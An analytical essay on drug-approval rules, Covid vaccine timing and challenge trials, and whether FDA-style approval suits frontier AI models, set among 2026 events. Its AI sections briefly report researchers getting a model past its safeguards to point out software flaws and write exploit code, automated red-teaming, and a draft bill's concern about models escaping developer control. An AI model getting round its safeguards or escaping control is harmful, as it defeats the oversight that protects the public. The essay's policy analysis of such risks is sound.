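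The best-known failure is Avastin for breast cancer, which the FDA approved in 2008 because the drug seemed to delay tumor growth by about five months. Later trials found a shorter delay and no gain in survival, while some patients suffered bleeding and other serious side effects. The agency revoked the approval in 2011, over the protests of women who believed the drug was keeping them alive.

Someone with advanced cancer and no other treatment might reasonably accept a 43% chance that a new drug has a proven benefit. That is much better than the chance that a drug that has only finished phase 1 will succeed, which is perhaps one in ten. The worse problem is that patients can wait many years to learn whether their drug has a benefit, and a company that is already selling it has little reason to hurry. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require companies to have the confirmatory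 trial under way before it grants approval.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA's plan to make one pivotal trial plus some confirmatory evidence the default would also loosen the requirements for ordinary drugs. Some of these drugs are already approved on one trial. In an earlier study, Downing and colleagues found that 37% of the uses approved from 2005 to 2012 rested on a single pivotal trial.

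A second trial mainly guards against approving a drug that looked effective by luck. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and a one in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two. How much this matters depends on how many of the drugs in phase 3 work. The table is for 100 drugs that reach phase 3, assuming that a working drug passes a trial 90% of the time.

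| | Approved on one trial | Approved only if two trials succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the 100 work | 45 useful, about 1 useless | 40 useful, almost no useless |
| 20 of the 100 work | 18 useful, 2 useless | 16 useful, almost no useless |

If half the drugs work, the one-trial rule adds four or five useful drugs for each useless one. If only a fifth work, it adds about one useful drug for each useless one. The rule therefore makes more sense in fields where drugs have often worked than in fields like Alzheimer's disease, where most have failed. It also saves money, but it saves less time than one might expect because companies often run both trials at once.

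This arithmetic covers only errors due to chance. A second trial can also reveal that the first was badly designed or enrolled patients unlike those who will take the drug.

The FDA's own 2017 report describes a case that might have ended differently under the new one-trial default. Qutenza, a capsaicin skin patch, was already approved for nerve pain after shingles. Its maker ran two similar trials in people with nerve pain from HIV, and patients got significant relief in only one. In 2012 the agency's advisers agreed that there wasn't substantial evidence that the patch worked for HIV nerve pain. Under the new default, the company might have run only the successful trial and offered the shingles approval as confirmatory evidence.

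Public comments on the draft guidance closed on August 24, as Eglovitch reported. Companies are already planning around it, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a trade column from December 3, advises them on stocking a single, more important trial. In ACRP's *Adjusting to Changes in Policy at HHS in 2026 and Beyond*, Catherine Gregor, an executive at a clinical trial software company, expects lower costs but is uneasy about who will decide which drugs still need two trials. Until the FDA answers that, the effect of the change is hard to predict.

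### Who would produce the evidence?

The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski defends drug approval on broader grounds, arguing that it makes companies find out what their drugs do. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, draws on her article "Dangerous Times" to argue that AI regulators should likewise aim to make companies find out what their systems do.

The argument for drug approval is that a company free to sell without proof that its drug works has good reason not to look for any. A large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A bad result can destroy the product, and a good one may also help competitors with similar drugs. Doctors can't easily tell whether a drug works from their own patients, many of whom would have got better or worse anyway. Requiring proof before sale forces the company to look for it. The AI Now Institute adds that FDA staff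 analyze the data themselves and sometimes reach different conclusions from the company.

The drugs sold before 1962 fit this account, since experts found little good evidence for many of them. So do dietary supplements, which American companies can sell without proving that they work. It was the government that paid for a large trial of ginkgo, which found in 2008 that the herb did not prevent dementia. But nobody can patent ginkgo itself, so its sellers would have had little reason to pay for a trial under any rules.

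Much medical evidence doesn't come from companies seeking approval. Publicly funded researchers ran RECOVERY, and insurers and hospitals can demand proof before they pay. The approval requirement can also prevent research, as it did when Squibb gave up its aspirin trial, and it doesn't ensure that results are made public. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that most studies of failed drugs never appear in a peer-reviewed journal. These are good reasons to publish more and to pay for more public trials, but public funders would struggle to replace the thousands of trials that companies now run because approval requires them.

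Most medical AI devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are similar enough to a device already on sale, which seldom requires a trial of whether patients do better. Lunde (2026) looked at all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or return to the hospital.

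Some trials may have escaped the search, and many of these devices do modest jobs. Software that measures the width of an artery on a scan needs to be accurate, and a trial that counted deaths would be a clumsy way to check that. But torcetrapib and factor VIIa also had the effects on cholesterol and bleeding that their makers claimed, and patients were no better off. Software that decides which patients a doctor sees first could fail in the same way. Hospitals and insurers could have insisted on outcome trials for such products without waiting for the FDA, but evidently they almost never did. Lunde adds that FDA clearance often makes it possible to sell the software in other countries, including poor ones where nobody has checked whether it suits local patients.

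## How strict should a gate be when both kinds of error kill?

Drug approval should be looser for diseases that kill quickly and have no good treatment than for milder ones. One calculation suggests accepting about eleven times the usual risk of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, but only half the usual risk for prostate cancer. Both figures depend heavily on how likely the drugs were to work in the first place. Starting Covid-19 vaccination a month earlier would probably have saved tens of thousands of American lives. But trials that deliberately infected volunteers, the most debated way to speed up vaccine testing, could hardly have been ready in time.

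### Approve, refuse or wait

Suppose officials must decide today about a drug that may or may not work. To lose as few lives as possible, they should approve it if

*chance it works × lives saved if it works > chance it doesn't × lives lost if it doesn't*

A hypothetical drug has a 60% chance of working. If it works, it saves 1,000 people a year. If it doesn't, its side effects kill 400 a year. On average, approval saves 600 lives a year and causes 160 deaths, so officials should approve it. With these stakes, they should approve any drug whose chance of working is above about 29%. If the side effects would kill 4,000 people a year instead of 400, the chance would have to be above 80%.

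Officials can also wait for more evidence. Suppose that a trial would settle whether the invented drug works, and that without the wait doctors would prescribe it for ten years before something better became available.

| Choice (invented numbers) | Average lives saved over ten years |
|---|---|
| Approve now and never find out | 4,400 |
| Wait for a one-year trial | 5,400 |
| Wait for a three-year trial | 4,200 |
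| Approve now, then withdraw the drug after two years if it doesn't work | 5,680 |

The one-year trial causes 600 deaths on average, because patients may be going without a drug that works, but it prevents 1,600 on average by keeping a bad drug off the market. Waiting stops being worthwhile if the trial takes longer than about two years and eight months.

Early approval with good monitoring does best in the table, but only if someone discovers the problem and acts on it. If that took more than three years and nine months, the one-year trial would save more lives. Vioxx stayed on sale for about four years after a trial first linked it to heart attacks.

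A trial is worth running only if its result could change the decision. If the invented drug had no side effects and patients had no other treatment to give up, officials would approve it whatever the trial showed. Waiting a year for the result would then cause 600 deaths and prevent none.

### The best threshold for each disease

The FDA normally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass a trial by luck. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls such conventional figures arbitrary because they don't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

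A stricter threshold also rejects more drugs that work, if the trial stays the same size. The next table shows the results for 100 hypothetical drugs, half of which work, tested in trials of the same size. In this example, approving a useless drug kills 100 people. Rejecting a drug that works leads to 1,000 deaths if the disease is deadly and 20 if it is milder.

| | 2.5% threshold | 20% threshold |
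|---|---|---|
| Working drugs rejected | 10 | 1.25 |
| Useless drugs approved | 1.25 | 10 |
| Deaths from both errors, deadly disease | 10,125 | 2,250 |
| Deaths from both errors, milder disease | 325 | 1,025 |

The looser threshold is far better for the deadly disease and far worse for the milder one.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, did this calculation with real data on 25 leading causes of death in the United States. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explains the method in detail. They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death), and made these assumptions:

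- A useless drug does nothing except cause side effects. From national data on injuries caused by medical treatment, they put this harm at 0.07 for every disease.
- Rejecting a working drug leaves patients with the disease, so the harm equals its severity. They calculated severity from deaths and disability, which gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.
- Both harms grow with the number of people who have the disease.
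- A larger trial exposes more volunteers to a drug that may be useless, and it delays a working drug for everyone. Each extra patient in each of the trial's two groups adds 0.004% of the harm of rejecting a working drug outright.
- Before the trial, the drug has a 50% chance of working.

They then searched for the trial size and threshold that together gave the lowest expected harm. These are some of the results from the 2015 version:

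| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The final paper gives ranges of 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

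The best threshold was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases, which supports critics who think the FDA is too cautious. But the study gives little support to their complaint that trials are too big. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the same benefit. The best trial was larger than that for 22 of the 25 diseases, because missing a working drug does so much harm that extra patients are worth enrolling.

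The FDA has traditionally demanded two successful trials, which amounts to a significance threshold of about 0.06%. The study's thresholds were far less strict for all 25 diseases. Accepting one trial would bring the agency nearer to them, though the model covers only errors due to chance.

The weakest assumption is the 50% chance of success. The FDA's figure for phase 3 is 25–30%, and cancer drugs do worse than average. Using a 30% chance in the same formula lowers the best threshold for pancreatic cancer from 28% to about 11%. With a 10% chance, it falls to about 4%, not far from the FDA's usual standard. The case for a much looser rule therefore holds only for drugs that already have good evidence.

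A loose threshold would also affect which drugs companies choose to test. If a useless drug had a 28% chance of approval, a company could expect to profit from testing it whenever approval was worth more than about 3.6 times the cost of the trial. To prevent this, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* proposes a threshold of roughly the cost of the trial divided by four times the revenue from approval.

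*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) uses a trial cost of $200 million. At that cost, the rule from the 2023 paper gives 2.5% for a drug that would earn $2 billion and 10% for one that would earn $500 million. A lucrative drug for a deadly cancer would then face a strict test, although the severity of the disease alone suggests a lenient one.

The FDA has not adopted either approach. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which start from an estimate of how likely a drug is to work and update it with the trial's results. These methods could in principle weigh the harms of both kinds of error. But the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expressed disappointment that the first approach in the guidance sets the standard for success by the conventional false-positive rate.

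### Eleven months to a Covid vaccine

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. The bioethicist Charles Weijer recounts in Cato Unbound's *SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Studies Should Not Be Permitted* (2021) that the first vaccine candidate existed three days later, and that human testing began 63 days after that. The FDA authorized this vaccine, Moderna's, on December 18, about 11 months after it was designed and a week after Pfizer's was authorized.

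Several teams have estimated how many lives an earlier start to COVID-19 vaccination would have saved. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) models the United States and Britain up to July 2021. Maxwell Tabarrok argued on his blog, Maximum Progress, that Americans could have had the vaccine by August 2020. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024) models a worldwide start on April 20, 2020.

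| Estimate | How much earlier | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Więcek and colleagues | 30 days | 53,000 in the US, 10,000 in the UK |
| Więcek and colleagues | 90 days | 130,000 in the US, 48,000 in the UK |
| Maximum Progress | About four months | 130,000–350,000 in the US |
| Barnsley and colleagues | 232 days | 8.3 million worldwide, excluding China |

The largest figure measures what the world would have gained from being much better prepared, not the losses regulators caused. In April 2020, only five weeks had passed since the first volunteers received Moderna's vaccine, and factories had not yet made the doses.

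Even the smaller figures depend on when the counting stops. Counting to the end of 2021 halves Więcek and colleagues' 90-day estimate for the United States, to 65,000, because people vaccinated earlier also lose protection earlier. The team works for 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for challenge trials, but the team's estimates are lower than some others. The economist Garett Jones, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022), thought getting vaccines even a few weeks earlier would have saved at least 100,000 Americans.

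For most of 2020, waiting was clearly worthwhile because nobody knew which vaccines worked. Maximum Progress concedes that handing out every candidate would have wasted supplies and given many people a false sense of protection.

By November the case for waiting was much weaker. Pfizer had planned to consider applying for authorization once 32 people in its trial had caught Covid. It waited for 94, and then another 11 days for safety data. If a vaccine is 90% effective, about 29 of 32 infections should occur in the placebo group. A useless vaccine would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 700,000 trials. The extra infections made the estimate of effectiveness more precise but were unlikely to change the decision.

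The FDA then took three weeks to review the application. At the rate implied by the 30-day estimate, that delay led to about 37,000 American deaths. A side effect that killed one person in 1,000 would already have killed about 20 of the roughly 20,000 people vaccinated in the trial. A side effect that killed one in 100,000 would probably not have appeared in another three weeks. The review also covered manufacturing quality, and it may have reassured the public. But even if an earlier start had reduced demand by 10%, starting 30 days earlier would still have saved 40,000 lives instead of 53,000.

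Officials could also have set a different standard for the people who had the most to gain from early vaccination. Więcek and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccinating nursing-home residents three months earlier would have saved 40,000 Americans. A healthy 25-year-old had much less reason to accept an unproven vaccine.

Governments as well as regulators caused delay. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* found that Brazil's government could have saved another 47,000 people over 60 by starting vaccination sooner.

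### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate half of a large group and wait for people to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect every participant, so they need far fewer people and get an answer within weeks. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed challenge trials for Covid vaccines in March 2020, in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*.

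Researchers would first find a dose of virus that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45 either a vaccine or a placebo, expose them to the virus, isolate them and give them excellent care. If the vaccine worked, they would give it to at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly, in a separate safety study without deliberate infection.

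Eyal and colleagues compared the trial participants to volunteer firefighters and living organ donors, who also accept danger to help others. They wanted to recruit people who were likely to catch the virus anyway, so the trial would add little to their risk.

On expected lives alone, the case for the proposal looks overwhelming. Suppose one young volunteer in 5,000 would die, which is probably too pessimistic. A trial of 100 people would then have a 2% chance of a death. If it had even a 1% chance of bringing vaccination forward by a month, it would save about 530 Americans on average. Więcek and colleagues similarly calculated that spending $100 million on speeding up trials would save 3,300 lives on average. They put the cost at about $300 per life, but their numbers give about $30,000, which is still cheap for saving a life.

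Ethicists raised several objections. The Hastings Center's *Accepting the Challenge* includes Ruth Macklin's argument that researchers should not infect people with a disease that has no accepted treatment. Other ethicists replied that the risk to young volunteers was no greater than risks regularly accepted in medical research.

*Back to WHAT?* objects that nobody knew enough about the virus, particularly its long-term effects, to justify enrolling even Covid researchers. Supporters could answer that volunteers can knowingly accept an uncertain risk, and that people in ordinary trials caught the same virus, although the researchers running those trials did not infect them.

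The viewpoint *Are SARS-CoV-2 Human Challenge Trials Ethical?* adds that results in healthy young people might not apply to others, and that the payments were suspiciously high. Eyal and colleagues had tried to deal with the first problem by measuring older people's immune responses in the safety study.

The most damaging objection was about timing. Evans (2020) argued in *Human Infection Challenge Studies* that researchers needed good reason to expect faster vaccines, not just the possibility of them, to justify the risk. Kahn, Henry and colleagues (2020) opposed challenge trials in *For now, it’s unethical to use human challenge studies*, published in October, when large conventional trials were well under way. Weijer later argued that challenge trials could not have made any vaccine arrive sooner.

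The evidence mostly supports Weijer. Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated trials starting in August 2020. If researchers could set up a challenge trial in 30 days, it beat the next best design by a month and saved 8,000 more Americans. If setup took 120 days, the advantage usually disappeared. In the simulations, licensing a vaccine through a challenge trial took 221 to 311 days. Pfizer's real trial began in late July and led to authorization in less than five months, helped by a very effective vaccine and a fast-spreading virus.

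### The British study

Britain ran the only challenge study ever set up and carried out during a pandemic. The government commissioned it in 2020, and a specially convened ethics committee approved it in February 2021. According to the Royal Free Hospital, which hosted the study, that was the same week the country reached its target of offering 15 million people a first dose of vaccine. Discussions about whether the study legally counted as a clinical trial had added to the delay.

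Between March and July 2021, researchers put drops of virus into the noses of 36 volunteers aged 18 to 30, who could receive up to £4,565 each. The aim was to find a safe dose and follow the infection from its first hours, not to test a vaccine. Of the 34 volunteers included in the analysis, 18 became infected. Nobody needed hospital care.

*Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* (Trender, Hellyer and colleagues, 2024) found that the infected volunteers did slightly worse than the others on tests of memory and thinking for at least a year. None of the infected volunteers had noticed any lasting change. *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’* (Chiu and Hampshire, 2025) defended the ethics of the study and reported no serious adverse events. The test results still give some support to the ethicists who had worried about unknown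 long-term effects. Eighteen infections are also far too few to measure a one-in-several-thousand risk of death.

The study began almost a year after Eyal and colleagues made their proposal, so preparation would have had to be much faster for a challenge trial to deliver vaccines by August 2020. *Use cases for human challenge trials* had warned that preparation would take many months and should start at once. Governments could do some of this work before the next pandemic, for instance by agreeing on what challenge-trial evidence regulators would accept.

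### Where the calculation stops working

Officials can estimate a new blood-pressure drug's chance of success because companies have tested many similar drugs. They have no such record for a new kind of danger, such as recombinant DNA in 1974. Suppose an experiment might start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives if the chance is one in 10,000, but ten if it is one in a million. Officials may have no evidence beforehand to show which estimate is right, yet their decision could depend on it. They can still limit the harm from a wrong guess, for example by requiring researchers to treat volunteers one at a time.

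Some harms continue after officials discover their mistake. The FDA can end a delay or withdraw a drug, but nobody can reliably recall an engineered microbe that has spread or a genetic change that children have inherited. Critics are right that permanence alone doesn't justify caution, since death from delay is as permanent as death from a bad drug. But a simple comparison of benefit and harm treats approval as revisable, so it undervalues waiting when officials can't revisit the decision.

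Adding up lives also ignores who agreed to take the risk. By that arithmetic, secretly infecting 100 prisoners with Covid would have been as good as infecting 100 volunteers. Supporters of challenge trials reject this, which is why they insisted on consent and on isolating participants so they couldn't infect anyone else. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge a related problem, that small benefits to many patients can outweigh devastating harm to a few when the two are added together. Officials can use a calculation to choose among options that respect people's rights, but they need another way to decide what those rights are.

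Finally, a calculation for one product can miss the damage that its failure does to other products. In 2017 Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, could make the disease worse in people who had never had it. More than 800,000 children in the Philippines had already received the vaccine. In surveys, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% in 2015 to 32% in 2018, and a large measles outbreak followed. Lost trust was probably only one cause of the outbreak, and nobody could have reliably estimated that loss when the government approved Dengvaxia. Excessive caution can damage trust too. After American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine for ten days in 2021 over rare blood clots, fewer Americans thought it was safe.

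## What review do frontier AI models face now, and would drug-style approval suit them?

No law in the United States, Britain or the European Union requires a company to get government permission before releasing a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Companies test their own models, and government institutes test some of them by agreement. Even so, in the summer of 2026 the US government kept one model offline for 19 days and delayed the full release of another by 13. Drug-style approval would suit these models poorly, mainly because they keep changing after release and nobody can say how likely the worst harms are. Approval at release would also have come too late to prevent the harm that several models did during testing in 2026.

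### Who tests the models

The leading companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous abilities and say what the companies will do if a model has one. OpenAI's framework has a level called "Critical" for hacking ability, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains why its new model, Sol, did not reach it. Sol found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome, along with some building blocks of an attack, but it did not put together a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards.

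OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the test and judged the result itself. The work may well have been careful, and the company admitted that its thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model. Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and report serious safety incidents, but nobody has to approve the framework or the model.

Two government institutes also test models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026. Both institutes depend on companies to give them access, and neither can stop a release.

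The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk", and the makers of such models must test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. But they can release a model without the Commission's approval. The FDA has similar powers over drugs already on sale, but companies also need its approval before they can sell a new drug.

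### An order that authorized no licensing

On May 6, 2026, Kevin Hassett, the White House's top economic adviser, said officials were considering an executive order on models that could create security weaknesses. Companies would release these models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The immediate worry was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws.

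The White House soon backed away from the comparison. In late May, President Trump postponed a signing ceremony because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump killed his own AI order* (Fortune, 2026). He signed an order on June 2. Its text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on May 22, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026).

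The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

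The FDA also has 30 days to review a first human trial, but that review is compulsory, whereas a company could decline to take part under the executive order. The tests covered only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, objected to the NSA's role, arguing that a model has not passed a safety review just because an intelligence agency has studied it in secret first. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order set up a framework for proper regulation but failed to make it mandatory.

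David Sacks, a White House adviser, reassured the industry that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order's text is weaker, stating only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The government remained free to use its other powers, and did so ten days later.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

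On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

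On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to point out several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that many weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the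 time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic had a large stake in this dispute, so its account should be read with some caution. If it is right, the order cut hundreds of millions of people off from a model to close a gap that other models left open. Officials may not have known that on June 12. They had a new report of a bypass in the model, and a less restricted version of it could attack software better than all but the most skilled people. A short pause while they investigated was defensible.

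The way the government imposed the Fable order is harder to defend. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government described its evidence only verbally. When the FDA puts a clinical trial on hold, it has up to 30 days to explain its reasons in writing, and it must say what the company has to fix. The Fable order ended in less than 30 days, but Anthropic had to work out for itself what the government wanted.

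### GPT-5.6 waits two weeks

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved, according to Axios' June 25 report *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

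OpenAI began a limited preview the next day and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The full release came on July 9.

| Model | Restricted from | Restored or fully released | Length | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 | July 1 | 19 days | Export-control order |
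| Claude Mythos 5 | June 12 | From June 26, for some US organizations | About 14 days for them | Export-control order |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 days | Government request |

The government may have caused less than 13 days of the GPT-5.6 delay. Fortune (2026) reported at the start of the preview that people outside OpenAI's automated system would spend two more weeks attacking the model before launch, so OpenAI might have waited for some of that testing anyway.

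In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official denied that the government had cleared the model: "No such permission is required or granted." That was legally correct, but two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the limited preview, the same administration had forced a competitor's model offline. A company in OpenAI's position would find it hard to treat a request as optional.

The agencies finished their voluntary testing framework in August. As of September 10, the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

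### Is an informal gate worse than a legal one?

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that drug-style approval would be a bad way to govern AI because it invites political favoritism and lets big companies influence their regulator. But an agency that Congress sets up has limited powers and must tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and let companies appeal. In June, by contrast, under what Londoño calls "a licensing system in disguise", Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and nobody had warned the industry that export controls could apply to a released model.

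This contrast in the article is slightly too favorable to the FDA. Elsewhere, the article accuses the agency of ordering extra reviews for political reasons, and a senior FDA official twice overruled the agency's own reviewers on Elevidys. The article also says Anthropic claimed the government had assured it that Fable 5 was safe, but Anthropic's June 12 statement says only that the government took part in testing Fable 5. Still, unlike Anthropic, a drug company that the FDA turns down knows what it was supposed to prove.

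Informal decisions also make motives hard to judge. Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "taking down Anthropic". The request to OpenAI less than two weeks later counts against that reading. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. If the government had published its criteria, outsiders could have checked these explanations against them.

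### Rival bills in Congress

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI.

Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that Congress has written into law. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it:

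- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.
- An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.
- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
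- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Anthropic's draft would nearly reverse the burden of proof used in drug approval. A drug stays off the market until its maker proves that it is safe and works, and even the looser drug law of 1938 required the company to show safety. Under the draft, a model could go on sale unless the government proved that it posed an imminent risk of disaster. That would be hard to prove, because a model that could help someone build a weapon may not pose an imminent risk until somebody tries to build one.

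Safety advocates were furious, and Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Hashim added that the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. That seems plausible, since the government didn't need to persuade a judge before it acted against Fable 5.

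### What approval needs in order to work

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) is the most careful account of whether the comparison with drugs holds. Carpenter, a political scientist, also wrote *Reputation and Power*. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before it can take a further step, such as selling a product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it.

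A drug regulator can insist on well-run tests because it can refuse to approve the product, and the results can give it grounds for refusing. Companies also test more than they otherwise would because the regulator is harder to convince than their own managers. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so even a rich company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. That incentive would probably carry over to AI companies, which replace their best models every few months.

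Other kinds of regulation have only one of the two parts. A rule requiring companies to report test results, for example, gives the regulator information but no veto.

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that drug approval relies on. The comparison with AI in the last column draws on their analysis.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can define | A molecule | A model that its maker and users keep modifying |
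| Companies the regulator can identify | The company that files for approval | A few well-known developers, and many companies that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Known harms, counted in large groups of patients | No settled tests, and some harms nobody has thought of |
| Testing the regulator can observe | Registered trials in hospitals | Private tests, which companies document unevenly |
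| Development the regulator can observe | Secret sales are difficult, partly because insurers pay only for recognized products | Large training runs are visible in data centers, but smaller changes may not be |
| Supporting industry and professions | A manageable number of companies, plus doctors, insurers and courts | Still taking shape |

### A product that keeps changing

A tablet contains the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy, but an AI model can change after testing. The developer or a customer can retrain part of it, or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks by itself. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval.

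Fable 5 shows how awkward drug-style approval would be for AI models. It shared its underlying model with Mythos 5 but had safeguards that made it suitable for the public. Three weeks after release, Anthropic added another safeguard to close a bypass. Requiring approval for every such change would have left the bypass open while the company waited, but exempting all changes would also have let it weaken the safeguards without approval.

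The FDA can combine evidence from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. But when something goes wrong with one version of an AI model, it may be unclear whether other versions have the same problem.

### Harms that nobody can put odds on

Drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. Many drugs can damage the liver, for instance, and doctors have spent decades learning how to measure that damage, how often it occurs and what happens to patients who have it. Unless a harm is very rare, it also occurs often enough in trials for statisticians to estimate the risk.

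Carpenter and Ezell see two gaps in knowledge about the harms of frontier AI. People can describe some possible harms but can't assign them probabilities, and they haven't yet imagined others. People also tend to assume that nothing can happen that is worse than what has already happened.

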